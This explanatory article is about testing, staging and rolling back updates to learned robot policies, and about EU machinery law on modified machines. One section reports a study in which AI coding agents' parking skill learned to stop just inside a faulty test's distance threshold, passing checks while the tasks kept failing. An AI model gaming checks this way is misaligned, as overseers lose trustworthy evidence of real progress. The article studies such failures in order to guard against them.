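The whole improvement comes from one update. If the two systems were equally good, a difference as large as 7 successes against 14 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The rejected update did little harm, since the robot succeeded in 44% of its 50 working episodes on that task, compared with 46% for the unchanged policy.

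On the mustard task, the researchers also forced the system to train and put the new policy into service without a trial. Its held-out success rate was 20% (4 successes), compared with 40% (8 successes) for the original policy. This suggests that unchecked updates can reduce performance, but chance would produce a gap this large about 30% of the time.

### What a short trial can detect

Suppose the incumbent succeeds 70% of the time, and a team adopts any candidate that scores at least 70% in its trial. The chance of adoption depends on the candidate's true success rate and on the length of the trial:

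| True success rate | 10 episodes | 20 episodes | 50 episodes | 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 65% | 61% | 57% | 55% |
| 80% | 88% | 91% | 97% | 99% |

In a ten-episode test, a candidate that is ten points worse than the incumbent passes more than a third of the time. If the team tests three such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 76%. The same test would also reject about one in eight candidates that are ten points better than the incumbent.

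Robo-COP's allowance makes the task check even easier to pass. A candidate needs only 6 out of 10 to pass against an incumbent with a 70% success rate, and a candidate with a 60% success rate scores at least that 63% of the time, even without help from the fallback. The system therefore depends heavily on its skill checks and reviewer when the trial is this short.

Choosing the best of several candidates creates a different error, because the highest test score tends to overstate that candidate's true success rate. If five candidates all have a true success rate of 70% and each is tested in ten episodes, the highest score will average 86%. The selected candidate therefore needs a fresh set of trials to estimate its success rate.

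Rare but serious failures take even longer to find. A candidate that breaks a glass in 2% of episodes has about a 60% chance of breaking none in a 25-episode trial. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breakage, the team would need about 150 episodes.

### Accepted changes that did not complete the task

Longer trials do not help if they measure the wrong thing. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) ran coding agents for 123 rounds on a simulated household robot. In each round, the robot attempted its tasks, and the agents tried to fix its failures by writing new skills or installing new models. The agents changed the robot's software instead of retraining a VLA, but they also had to decide which updates to accept.

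The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which took about 15 steps. A new skill had to fix a recorded failure and then pass tests against the old version in new scenes. People were allowed to repair the testing system but not to write skills.

Fifty-seven changes passed the tests over several weeks. The robot failed the fridge task all 486 times and a cabinet task all 256 times. It succeeded at placing an object in a sink in 14 of 230 attempts, but an intermediate step had failed in nine of those 14. Most of the sink successes were accidents in which the object fell in.

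One faulty test checked whether the robot had parked close enough to reach an object. It accepted any position where the base of the arm was within 0.85 metres of the object. The agents' parking skill learned to stop just inside that limit, and 276 of its recorded successes were between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. The arm could not complete the grasps that followed. The agents' description of the robot also left out its adjustable torso, which would have let it reach the top shelf.

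Other tests were too lenient or too noisy. In one period, 22 changes passed without doing better or worse than the old version in any new scene. When Wang repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new versions' results had differed, 16 of the differences disappeared. Some tests were too strict. One required a change to fix 60% of the recorded cases of a failure, but there were often only two cases, so a change that fixed one of them failed the test.

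People made 113 repairs to the testing system, about two for every change it accepted. Agents had diagnosed several of the faults, usually when explaining why they had declined to change a skill.

### Three conditions for improvements to add up

Wang argues that accepted changes improve a robot only if the evidence shows why it failed, the agent can make the necessary fix, and the test can detect whether the fix helped.

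The logs were often misleading. When the arm stopped short of an object, the log recorded "no grasp contact", which was true but led the agents to work on the grasp. They did much better when the log gave the actual cause of a failure. For example, the condiments started out of the robot's view, and once the testing system reported this, an agent requested a model for choosing camera positions, found a bug in it and built a search skill. By round 16, this kind of failure had disappeared.

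When agents don't have the fix they need, they can end up writing complicated workarounds, as they did for the skill of finding the top shelf. The robot's image models could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was at the top. The agents tried to make up for this with geometric rules, and the skill grew to 3,056 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. A vision-language model found the right shelf in all four images that Wang tried. The agents began to install such models only after a person suggested it, and the robot's skills never called them.

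The third condition is hard to meet in a long task, because most attempts end before they reach the step that has changed. If step $j$ becomes more reliable by $\Delta p_j$, task success rises by

$$\Delta S=\pi_j\,\Delta p_j\prod_{i>j}p_i$$

where $\pi_j$ is the chance of reaching the step and the product is the chance of completing every step after it. Suppose a better grasp succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%, but the robot reaches the grasp in only 10% of attempts and completes the rest of the task in 20% of those where the grasp works. Task success rises by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.6 percentage points.

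From round 66 on, 57% of attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step, and only 2.7% completed the first four steps. A new grasp in round 118 beat the old one in repeated comparisons, including one on a task the agents had never seen, but none of the next 60 attempts completed its task. Starting some trials just before the changed step would show the effect of the change more clearly.

This evidence comes from one run in one simulated kitchen, with no control group. Wang switched the agents to a different language model partway through, later raised its reasoning effort, and kept repairing the tests, so the records don't establish how much each problem mattered or whether another agent would have completed the task. ENPIRE's agents reached 99% success on shorter physical tasks with verifiers they couldn't edit, so the failure was not inevitable. The evidence for the parking error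 is still convincing because the recorded distances show it directly.

### Releasing an update in stages

A fixed set of regression trials shows whether a new policy has lost an old skill. For the cup robot, the set might include plastic and glass cups, a nearly full tray, and two similar cups side by side. The side-by-side cups matter because the success rate can rise even as the robot delivers the wrong cup more often.

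A fixed set of trials becomes less informative as the team keeps choosing policies that pass it. In Wang's experiment, the simulator reused four starting scenes per task, and from round 90 to round 102 the outcomes on the fridge and cabinet tasks were the same every time. Wang recommends keeping a fixed set, spending part of each round on new scenes, and reserving a separate set of trials that the team never uses to decide which changes to accept. The experiment did not test this advice, but the reasoning is sound.

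The statistical check that Ma and Wu simulated rejected most updates even after long tests, while LWD sent new policies to every robot within about a minute, with no test described. Neither extreme looks attractive for a working fleet. A staged release is a middle option in which a few robots try the new policy first while the others keep the current one.

Suppose 100 cup robots each run 200 episodes a day, and a candidate that passed its early tests succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the incumbent. Installing the candidate on every robot would cause 2,000 extra failures a day. If two robots instead alternate between the candidate and the incumbent, each version gets 200 episodes a day, and the candidate causes 20 extra failures. About 157 episodes per version give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, so one day is usually enough.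 Alternating on the same robots also prevents a worn gripper from making one version look worse.

If the candidate does well, the team can extend it to ten robots at different sites and then to the rest. Each stage should last at least a full shift because some problems build up slowly. In AutoEval, for example, the motors began to affect results only after about eight hours. The team should also decide in advance what would stop the release, with separate limits for overall success and serious failures, because it is otherwise tempting to explain away a bad first day.

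### Keeping a way back

A rollback puts the previous version back into service. This is quick if the team has kept the whole configuration of each release, not just the weights. The saved configuration should include the failure monitor and its threshold, since a probe like SAFE's is specific to one version of the policy.

A rejected policy can still affect a robot's behavior through the notes Robo-COP keeps. If a candidate keeps missing a cup during its trial, the orchestrator may write a note advising against using the VLA to grasp cups. After the rollback, that note would discourage use of the incumbent, even though the incumbent had never made the mistake. Robo-COP therefore marks such advice as unverified whenever it adopts or rejects a policy, so that it can be tested again in later episodes.

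Episodes from a bad release can also remain in the training data. If engineers tag every episode with the policy version that produced it, they can find these episodes and check their labels before the next round of training.

Rolling back to an old policy may not be safe if the robot's hardware or surroundings have changed since that policy was last in use. For example, new cups may have arrived, or someone may have replaced the gripper pads. Running the old policy on one or two robots, or repeating its regression trials from time to time, would show whether it is still safe to restore.

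### What EU law requires when a robot changes

An update can also change who is legally responsible for a robot. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), covers digital as well as physical changes to machines after sale. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027.

A change is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong. Anyone who makes such a change in a professional capacity takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a risk assessment, technical documentation and a declaration that the machine meets the rules.

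| Change to the cup robot | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The maker installs a retrained policy that it planned for in its original risk assessment | Not a substantial modification |
| A café retrains the robot to carry knives, which requires a new safety scanner and changes to the safety controls | A substantial modification, so the café takes on the manufacturer's duties |
| A café retrains the robot, and it drops more cups but needs no new protection | Not a substantial modification |

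The definition leaves out planned updates, but the manufacturer must still consider them before sale. Its risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's "self-evolving behaviour". The explanatory text of the European Union's adopted *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) adds that the assessment should address foreseen software updates. A company that plans to retrain its robots every month therefore needs to decide at the start what the updates may change, such as the objects a robot handles or the area it moves in.

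Manufacturers must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years. If they have reason to believe that a machine they sold doesn't meet the rules, they must correct, withdraw or recall it immediately, and inform national authorities if it presents a risk. Rolling back an update could be part of that correction, but only if the manufacturer knows which version each robot has.

The rules are stricter when machine learning performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person comes close. If that system has self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer must involve an outside body in the assessment. A policy that only moves cups would normally fall outside this category. The regulation's definitions don't cover "self-evolving behaviour", so it's unclear whether the term includes a model that engineers retrain every month and freeze between releases. According to *The new machinery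 regulation is published*, by CEMA, a trade association for farm machinery makers, software that performs a safety function will also have to store data each time it makes a decision.

In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moves most of the AI Act's requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add more detailed health and safety requirements for high-risk AI, which must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Monitoring a learned safety system for drift would then probably become a legal duty.

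In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protections unsettled for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The gap they describe is real for requirements specific to AI, but the general machinery rules will still apply from January 2027, and the AI Act's high-risk rules for other kinds of product also start in August 2028.

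Manufacturers can use technical standards to show that they comply. A machine that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to satisfy the requirements that standard covers. A robot safety standard such as ISO 10218 creates this presumption only once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal. Until standards for AI in machinery exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers of high-risk systems can rely on those developed for the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises companies without a harmonised standard to follow to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology.
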